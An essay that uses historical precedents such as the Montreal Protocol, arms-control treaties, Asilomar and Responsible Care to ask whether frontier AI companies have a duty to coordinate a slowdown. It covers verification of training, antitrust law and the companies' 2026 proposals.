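Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap chemicals that don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

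*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes a CFC industry with fewer than six major producers. The largest, DuPont, had more than half of American capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's.

The United States at first acted almost alone. Consumer companies began to drop CFC sprays in 1975, and regulators banned most of them in 1978. Most European governments refused to do the same, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept supplying CFCs to spray-can makers. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. In a March 1987 memo kept in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024), the US Commerce Department argued that acting alone had not reduced emissions in the 1970s and "would be no more successful" in the 1980s.

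DuPont's own account contradicts the first half of that. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont said world production fell after the restrictions on aerosols and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. European rivals therefore didn't replace everything the Americans had stopped making. Production later recovered mainly because people bought more refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, which the ban on sprays didn't cover.

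### DuPont changes its position

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they were a serious threat. But in 1980 it helped organise a lobby against further regulation, and soon afterwards it dropped its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer DuPont's scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tried.

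In the September 1986 statement, DuPont supported a limit on worldwide emissions, adding that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty, since strict American regulation looked likely and a treaty would bind ICI and Atochem too. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, recounts that the company still objected to acting alone and told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

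On 4 March 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request that the company stop making CFCs, writing that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, and three weeks after the refusal DuPont announced that it would stop, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. It hadn't yet developed replacements, and company officials said that those for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

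Inside DuPont, one argument for leaving the CFC business was competition. The vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that if the company didn't announce a withdrawal, other producers would do so first and take the credit. Two American rivals, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, did say they would leave the business. An official of the refrigeration industry still suspected that somebody would "fill the gap", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. By then, however, governments had agreed on a treaty that limited how much of the gap anyone could fill.

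### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

In February 1987, delegates from thirty nations left a meeting in Vienna with almost nothing settled, and the U.S. Commerce Department saw "little prospect" of persuading other countries to join a treaty that year. But in September, countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required members to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, and gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten more years to comply.

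The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without risking being bound while most of its competitors were free.

Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of its taking effect. UNEP's *Article 4* also required members to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from outsiders. They then had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included electronics. A country that hadn't joined could escape the import bans by showing that it was obeying the same limits.

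These rules mattered because each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest. Suppose a country would save 10 million dollars a year by continuing to use cheap CFCs, and earns 3 million a year from selling refrigerators to each tenth of the world market. If the treaty's members make up a fifth of that market, staying out costs the country 6 million in lost exports, so it does better outside. Once members make up two thirds, the loss rises to 20 million and the country does better to join.

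### How much was due to substitutes and profit?

A good deal of evidence supports the cynical view that CFC producers accepted limits because they stood to profit. CFCs had become a poor business by the 1980s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were freely available. A legal limit would also make the remaining CFCs scarce, and the US Environmental Protection Agency expected this to earn the five American producers about $7 billion. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough and was using the treaty to exploit it.

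Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were ready before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. She compared American patents mentioning 14 candidate molecules with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the signing, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 percent using a more cautious method. The number climbed over several years, whereas companies hiding finished inventions would probably have filed their patents all at once in 1987.

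Chemists had known about molecules of this kind since the 1930s, but they lacked a cheap way to make them in bulk, evidence that they were safe, and equipment that could use them. DuPont spent more than $30 million on this work in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). Thirteen producers also pooled their testing for toxicity and environmental effects while they competed to sell the chemicals.

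So substitutes made the agreement possible mainly because companies expected they could develop them. DuPont had said this would take about five years with the right incentives. As the work succeeded, governments could agree to more, and in 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

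Profit explains why DuPont stopped resisting a treaty better than it explains when. In 1980 the company already knew of possible substitutes for CFCs, but it lobbied against restrictions rather than for them. It dropped its opposition after the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. In Maxwell and Briscoe's view, the treaty needed the science, the politics and the profit motive together.

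### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. His advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use for a country that could retaliate with nuclear ones. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which gave the leading country a reason to stop even if nobody else did.

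The American decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries promised not to develop or keep such weapons. The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, an explanation Meselson himself found plausible for years before he led the research that disproved it in the 1990s. Western governments learned how large the programme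 was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own in 1969, as the competitor argument predicts. But the argument also requires that restraint left the United States worse off, and there is little sign that it did. American nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack both before and after 1969. Keeping the American programme might not have restrained the Soviet one either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. Without inspections, neither side could show the other that it had stopped.

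### Nuclear treaties

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb ever tested the following month.

In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. This was a conditional commitment, a public promise to hold back if others do so too. Eight weeks later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because instruments couldn't reliably tell small ones from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. They banned what each could detect from outside the other's territory. (Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb had relied on the same idea.)

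The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. It hardly slowed the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Five nuclear states could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. International inspectors track the members' uranium and plutonium, because a bomb programme needs one or the other.

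Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty and the protection offered by nuclear allies are two reasons why far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared. But Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. India never joined, objecting that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries allowed to have the bomb and countries forbidden to have it.

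### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including two inventors of the new technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the dangers.

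As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The pause ended in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

This is the closest precedent for researchers stopping one another without a treaty, but they had an easier task than AI companies do. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants. Hardly anyone was selling a product yet, so a scientist who paused for seven months risked missing a discovery but not losing customers.

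### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also tried restraint without governments. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes covered more than a hundred practices, including pollution prevention and emergency planning. But the codes set no targets for emissions, and companies graded their own progress. One board member described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

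In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether the programme's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The programme covered 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

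Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. King and Lenox also found that after the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2.

The study is much better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it made them worse. Members' figures may look worse because they reported their emissions more fully or had made the easy improvements earlier. When King and Lenox looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, they found no statistically significant effect. The association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors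 can impose on one another.

King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power companies, which set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. That body twice passed its findings on a company to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Responsible Care later moved in the same direction. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

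### Which conditions does AI have?

| Case | Main parties | Outside checks | Penalty | Alternative to the forbidden thing | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few large producers and their governments | Production and trade figures | Loss of trade | New chemicals, expected within about five years | The United States, later DuPont |
| Biological weapons | Two superpowers | None | Almost none | Nuclear weapons | The United States |
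| Atmospheric tests | Three governments | Detection from a distance | The others resume testing | Underground tests | The United States |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Nearly all countries | Inspectors | Sanctions, in some cases | Protection by an ally, civilian nuclear power | The superpowers, which kept their own weapons |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Colleagues, later funders | Loss of reputation, later of grants | Safer experiments | Berg |
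| Responsible Care | More than a hundred companies | None at first | Expulsion, never used | Cleaner production | Large chemical companies |

The small number of leading AI companies would help an agreement, since the four American leaders are about as many as the major CFC producers were. But the Chinese companies behind them would have to join before long. The Montreal Protocol got poorer countries to join by offering them money and extra time. An AI agreement that simply froze the present ranking would give China the same complaint that India had about nuclear weapons.

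Some AI companies are also willing to hold back first, at least a little, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. DuPont's experience suggests that holding back achieves more when the company also asks for rules that bind its rivals. It also suggests that rivals will look for a hidden motive, and that having one doesn't necessarily make the rules a bad idea.

Superintelligence has no substitute like those chemists found for CFCs, and a government that thinks superintelligence would decide a war won't accept a slightly worse product. Companies are better placed, because they can keep selling their existing models during a pause. If every frontier company had to slow down, each would save some of the enormous cost of training the next model without losing customers to the others. A joint limit could then be profitable, as it was for the makers of CFCs. That prospect wouldn't persuade a company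 whose investors are paying for superintelligence itself.

Members of an AI agreement could penalize countries that stayed out by refusing to sell them advanced chips. American firms design most of these chips, and Huawei's output is far smaller than Nvidia's, so a country that was cut off would fall behind. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that hadn't joined could still trade if they kept to its limits, which gave them a reason to comply. Chip controls don't currently give China a similar reason, because the United States restricts sales whatever China does about safety. They would do so only if the United States were willing to relax them in return for restraint.

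### Can anyone verify AI training?

One expert thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Verification is a large part of the difficulty, but some verification is already possible. The biggest training runs need tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of Huawei's site from its cooling units, although the top of their range was four times the bottom. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could also track the chips, much as they track uranium.

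A satellite picture can show roughly how many chips a building could cool, but not what the chips inside are computing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run AI agents that do research. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would choose some snapshots and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the recorded steps produced them. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of cheating.

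The scheme depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are and being able to check them without exposing the developer's secrets. Better algorithms are another problem, because a dangerous model that needs a giant data centre this year may need a much smaller one later. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pretraining. The model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do for customers. Outsiders could therefore check a halt to pretraining more easily than Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research.

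Inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to catch serious ones before the cheater benefits. If a secret training run takes four months to produce a dangerous lead and inspectors notice it after one, the other side has three months to respond. If they take five months to notice, the agreement fails to protect anyone. The West took more than fifteen years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and could tolerate the delay because it also had nuclear weapons to protect it.

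The four American companies would be much easier to check than China. Their government could require them to admit inspectors, their employees can report violations, and Anthropic already admits outside evaluators. A first agreement between the United States and China might have to resemble the test ban of 1963. It would cover the largest data centres and training runs, which each side has some chance of detecting, and leave smaller ones for later. It would be worth having only while the most dangerous models need very large data centres.

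## Do AI companies have a duty to coordinate?

Paul Berg postponed his own experiment before he asked other biologists to hold off, and Kennedy offered to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for as long as other states also refrained. Both acted as though their rivals' behaviour could change. A chief executive who thinks the AI race is dangerous may say that stopping alone would be useless because the others would carry on. If that is right, the problem can be solved only if the others agree to stop too, which seems more like a reason to approach them than to do nothing.

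### When other people's unwillingness is an excuse

Being unwilling to do a duty does not excuse anyone from it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin starts from this point in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) and asks whether other people's unwillingness can be an excuse when a duty requires several people to act. He thinks it excuses a person who would have done their part if the others had done theirs, but people cannot all excuse one another in this way.

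Suppose it takes two people to lift a beam off an injured man. If Ann is ready to lift and Bill walks away, Ann has an excuse. If both stand and watch, and each truthfully says that the other wouldn't have helped, neither has an excuse.

Two AI companies could be in either position. They could also both be willing to slow down while each wrongly expects the other to refuse. This honest mistake excuses them for a while, but either company could correct it by saying publicly what it would do. The mistake is no longer honest if a company keeps quiet to avoid finding out whether the other would slow down.

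The excuse applies only to steps that achieve nothing unless other companies take them too. One person can't free a man trapped under a beam that takes several people to lift, but a company that tests its agents more safely removes one source of danger whatever its rivals do.

Goodin's condition might still allow a willing company to simply wait. Elizabeth Cripps asks more of the willing in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), a book about individuals whose own emissions are too small to matter much. These individuals could promote collective action, cut their emissions to what a fair scheme would allow, or help the victims directly. Cripps puts promoting collective action first because someone who only lives as if the scheme existed achieves little. By that standard, a company that paused without pressing others to join it would do less of its duty than one that kept training while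 working hard for an agreement.

That conclusion would be suspiciously convenient for AI companies, and Cripps's reason for it doesn't fully apply to them. One household's emissions are trivial, but one frontier company could cause a catastrophe by itself, so it has to be careful as well as campaign.

Philosophers also disagree about who has the duty. The AI industry has no board and can't make decisions, though people often say that it should slow down. Stephanie Collins argues that a group of this kind cannot have duties, but that each member must take steps towards the shared result, respond to what the others do, and if necessary help set up an organisation that can act for them all. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks that people can hold an obligation together before they organise. For example, two strangers can share an obligation to rescue a drowning child if the rescue needs them both. Each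 should ask what the two of them ought to do and then do her share. An executive who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma asks only how his own company can best respond to whatever the others do. Both views imply that he cannot leave the duty to "the industry".

### Why a few powerful companies owe more

The head of a frontier AI company is much better placed to bring about an agreement to slow down than a motorist is to bring about a climate treaty, partly because there are so few people to persuade. Suppose that a slowdown fails unless every company joins, and that each rival has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. A company with three rivals then has about a one in three chance of getting an agreement (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). With thirty rivals, the chance would be about one in 44,000.

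An offer to stop first also means more to rivals when it comes from a company near the front than from one that has already fallen behind. And the stakes are so high that even a small chance of success is valuable. If a joint slowdown would cut the risk of everybody dying by two percentage points, an attempt with a one-in-twenty chance of success would cut it by an expected tenth of a point. At 80 million lives per percentage point, that is eight million expected lives saved, for an attempt that would take some of executives' and lawyers' time.

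Such figures make it hard to deny that AI companies have a duty to try to coordinate, but they don't show how much a company must give up in trying. We don't usually expect people to ruin themselves to rescue strangers. A company's ruin is less terrible than a person's, since its investors took a risk and its engineers can find other work, but a bankrupt company also loses its influence over its rivals.

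Futility limits the duty too, because nobody has to keep asking people who are certain to refuse. But a company needs evidence that its competitors would refuse, and the best evidence is usually how they responded to a serious offer. AI companies have to find this out, whereas Rendall could simply stipulate that nothing George said would stop the other chemist.

### What the duty would require

The least demanding step is a conditional commitment, like Kennedy's on nuclear tests, because a company gives up nothing unless its rivals accept. To be useful, the commitment has to specify who must join, what everyone would stop doing and for how long, and who would check compliance.

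Rivals won't rely on a promise they can't check, so a company should also open itself to inspection, though this means less secrecy and some embarrassment. Supporting binding rules is more demanding, because the rules might pass. It means backing particular laws and not paying lobbyists to defeat them. A joint limit goes further, because the company has to slow down, though its rivals do too. Unilateral restraint is the most demanding step, since the company holds back without a promise from anyone else.

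These steps are ordered by how much the company must sacrifice, which is a poor guide to how much good they do. A law that binds everyone could easily do more good than a short pause by one company. But a company that has skipped the steps requiring little sacrifice is in a weak position to argue that the others would be futile.

Unilateral restraint doesn't have to mean stopping. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested in June that the company with the best model should not use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else could. By definition, Howard argued, the frontier would then stay where it was. That is too quick, because the leader's staff could still make progress with an older model, and a rival with access to the best one might overtake the leader and then ignore the rule. It would still cost the leader less than a pause. (Howard doesn't want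 AI to slow down. He was pointing out what companies that do want this could have done already.)

### What the companies offered in 2026

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It added that "we expect that we would" do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is nearly a conditional commitment, but an expectation is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also pointed out that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed end and someone to adjudicate.

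Outlook Business reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Anthropic didn't want a pause and was talking about one to help its upcoming share sale. Anthropic's sincerity matters under Goodin's standard, because a company is excused only if it is genuinely willing to pause. Outsiders can't observe that willingness directly, but a rival could have tested Anthropic's offer by accepting it.

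In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so it is a more modest request than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on every AI company to pause for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed that letter and no company paused.

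The 2026 statement is more remarkable for who signed it than for what it requests. The signatories include Amodei, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and some of them run the companies putting that pressure on the others. If they are all as willing as their signatures suggest, they can't keep citing one another's unwillingness. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller company Thinking Machines, recognized this and signed partly to let everybody know that others also saw a possible need to coordinate. He said he would like the companies to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

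Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

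On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which at least brings the main American rivals together.

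Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies took on no new legal obligations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote as though the matter were settled.

Two more proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants in law. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a company loses ground by waiting only if its competitors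 don't wait too.

The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved.

To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing blindly among eight words. Companies could compare their models if they all used the same text, but perplexity may miss much of what matters here, because a model that learns to carry out long tasks by trial and error can become much more capable without getting any better at predicting text.

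Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. So OpenAI has not yet made an offer that a rival could accept.

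| | What companies have promised | What they have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | An international effort to develop tools for pacing |
| Amodei's plan, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Limits agreed among companies, then among governments |
| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and regular meetings at six companies | Possible laws at some later date |
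| Amodei's plan, November | A 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic | A federal law, including a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | No particular action | Shared limits on capability |

No new law makes any of the promises binding, though a regulator might treat breaking one as deceiving customers. Several American states already make AI companies publish their safety practices. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such transparency was no longer enough.

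Anthropic has gone furthest, by letting evaluators in and delaying its next model. OpenAI stopped training in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Both have therefore taken some of the steps that put a company at the greatest disadvantage, if only briefly. Yet neither seems to have published, in a usable form, the kind of commitment that would disadvantage it least, such as a promise to stop a specified kind of training for six months if three named rivals do the same. The innocent explanation is that their lawyers would object.

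### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI and competition, warns that a joint pause could be illegal per se because on its face it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

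Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people.

The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until somebody had found a way to make them safe. Felstead thinks companies would run little risk if each decided for itself whether to pause, since there would be no agreement to prosecute, but a serious risk if they signed a contract with one another. It would be easier to defend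 an arrangement in which each company signed separately with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued the four leading American AI companies, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Altman had endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours, and Elon Musk of xAI had backed its direction. The claim looks weak on Felstead's account of the law, because similar statements are not ordinarily an agreement. A precise conditional commitment would be riskier, because a rival that publicly accepted it would come close to making a deal. Even a company that expects to win may fear years of litigation and the risk of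 paying triple damages if it loses.

The fear also discourages much milder cooperation, such as the joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling of resources mentioned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Lawfare has suggested that Congress could protect such work with an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Without waiting for Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

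A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Asking for one is also fairly safe, because American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for legislation, even if it would limit competition between them. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a decent excuse for not signing a joint limit, but not for failing to support binding rules.

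### Who would gain from the rules?

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit its largest members. Audits and evaluators are a fixed cost. If they cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $20 million would spend 50%. Sacks also says the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

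Lawmakers could exempt companies that train nothing near the frontier. They couldn't safely exempt every small developer, because safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their protections, as VandeHei and Allen report. But the charge of regulatory capture is much weaker against some of Amodei's proposals than others. Making companies wait before they use a new frontier model for research would affect almost only the handful that have such models. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the new rules. A company seeking favorable regulation would more likely ask Congress to override the states and limit its liability.

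OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its executives have led lobbying through Leading the Future, a political fund that promotes policies the AI industry favors, and Brockman has been a major donor, according to Fortune (2026). Seven months later he signed the call for shared limits. Opposing some rules while supporting others can be consistent, but the candidates and bills the fund opposes from now on could be reasonable evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a limit.

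In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the companies shouldn't be setting the pace in the first place. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and that his proposals all help Anthropic. Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who works beside engineers earning several times as much may also soon apply to join them. Critics of METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, add that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gives the evaluators.

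These are good reasons not to rely on inspection that a company can end when it likes. They are weaker reasons to reject a duty to coordinate. Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which would address part of Karpf's complaint, though Karpf would still object to Amodei choosing the terms. A company can do its part by publishing what it knows, supporting limits even when they hurt it, and letting others set those limits.

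### What if China or Washington won't cooperate?

Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips. He also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese officials could fairly reply that he is asking them to help America slow down safely and to stay behind while it does. Amodei's answer to Americans who fear losing the race is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but that doesn't give China a reason to agree.

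If companies have a duty to persuade their rivals to coordinate, they need to offer terms those rivals could reasonably accept. Only the American government can offer China chips, but Anthropic is partly responsible for the government's position, because Amodei is asking Congress for three more bills to restrain China. Unconditional export controls create a dilemma, because they give China little reason to cooperate but also lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the employees' statement with the warning that pacing will work only if countries do it together and that doing it badly could make things worse.

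China's best models are a few months behind, so the American companies could still limit themselves for that long without China. They need the federal government's help to do so, or at least its permission. Trump has told them to police themselves, but they may face triple damages under antitrust law if they do it together.

The government also has some control over the pace. In the two months before the employees' statement, Fortune reported, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Officials had few published rules for doing this. The administration can evidently hold back a frontier model when it wants to, so its refusal to set a general limit is a choice.

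Goodin's argument helps explain what is wrong with that choice. He argues that we have no general duty to help other people do their duty, but that we probably have a duty to let them do it. We owe this mainly to the people they would be doing their duty to, rather than to them. If the AI companies owe the public a joint limit, then a government that blocks it wrongs the public much more than it wrongs Anthropic or OpenAI.

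The government doesn't have to permit every agreement that companies call a safety measure, since competitors have often used noble purposes to cover collusion. That risk is a reason for the government to write the limit itself. Governments also have a duty to protect their citizens, which requires more than letting companies coordinate. So if the law prevents the companies from agreeing on a joint limit, the duty to create one falls mainly on Congress and the president, who can change the law.

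The companies still have a duty to do what remains legal. Each can admit inspectors, support a particular bill, stop funding the bill's opponents, and decide on its own to hold back. A company that does all this and still can't get a joint limit has the same excuse Ann had when Bill walked away. That excuses the company for the lack of an agreement, but not for testing its own agents carelessly.

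It is harder to say how long a company must keep trying to coordinate. If others firmly refuse a serious offer, the company needn't repeat it constantly, but refusals don't always last. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only seven months after a treaty had seemed out of reach.
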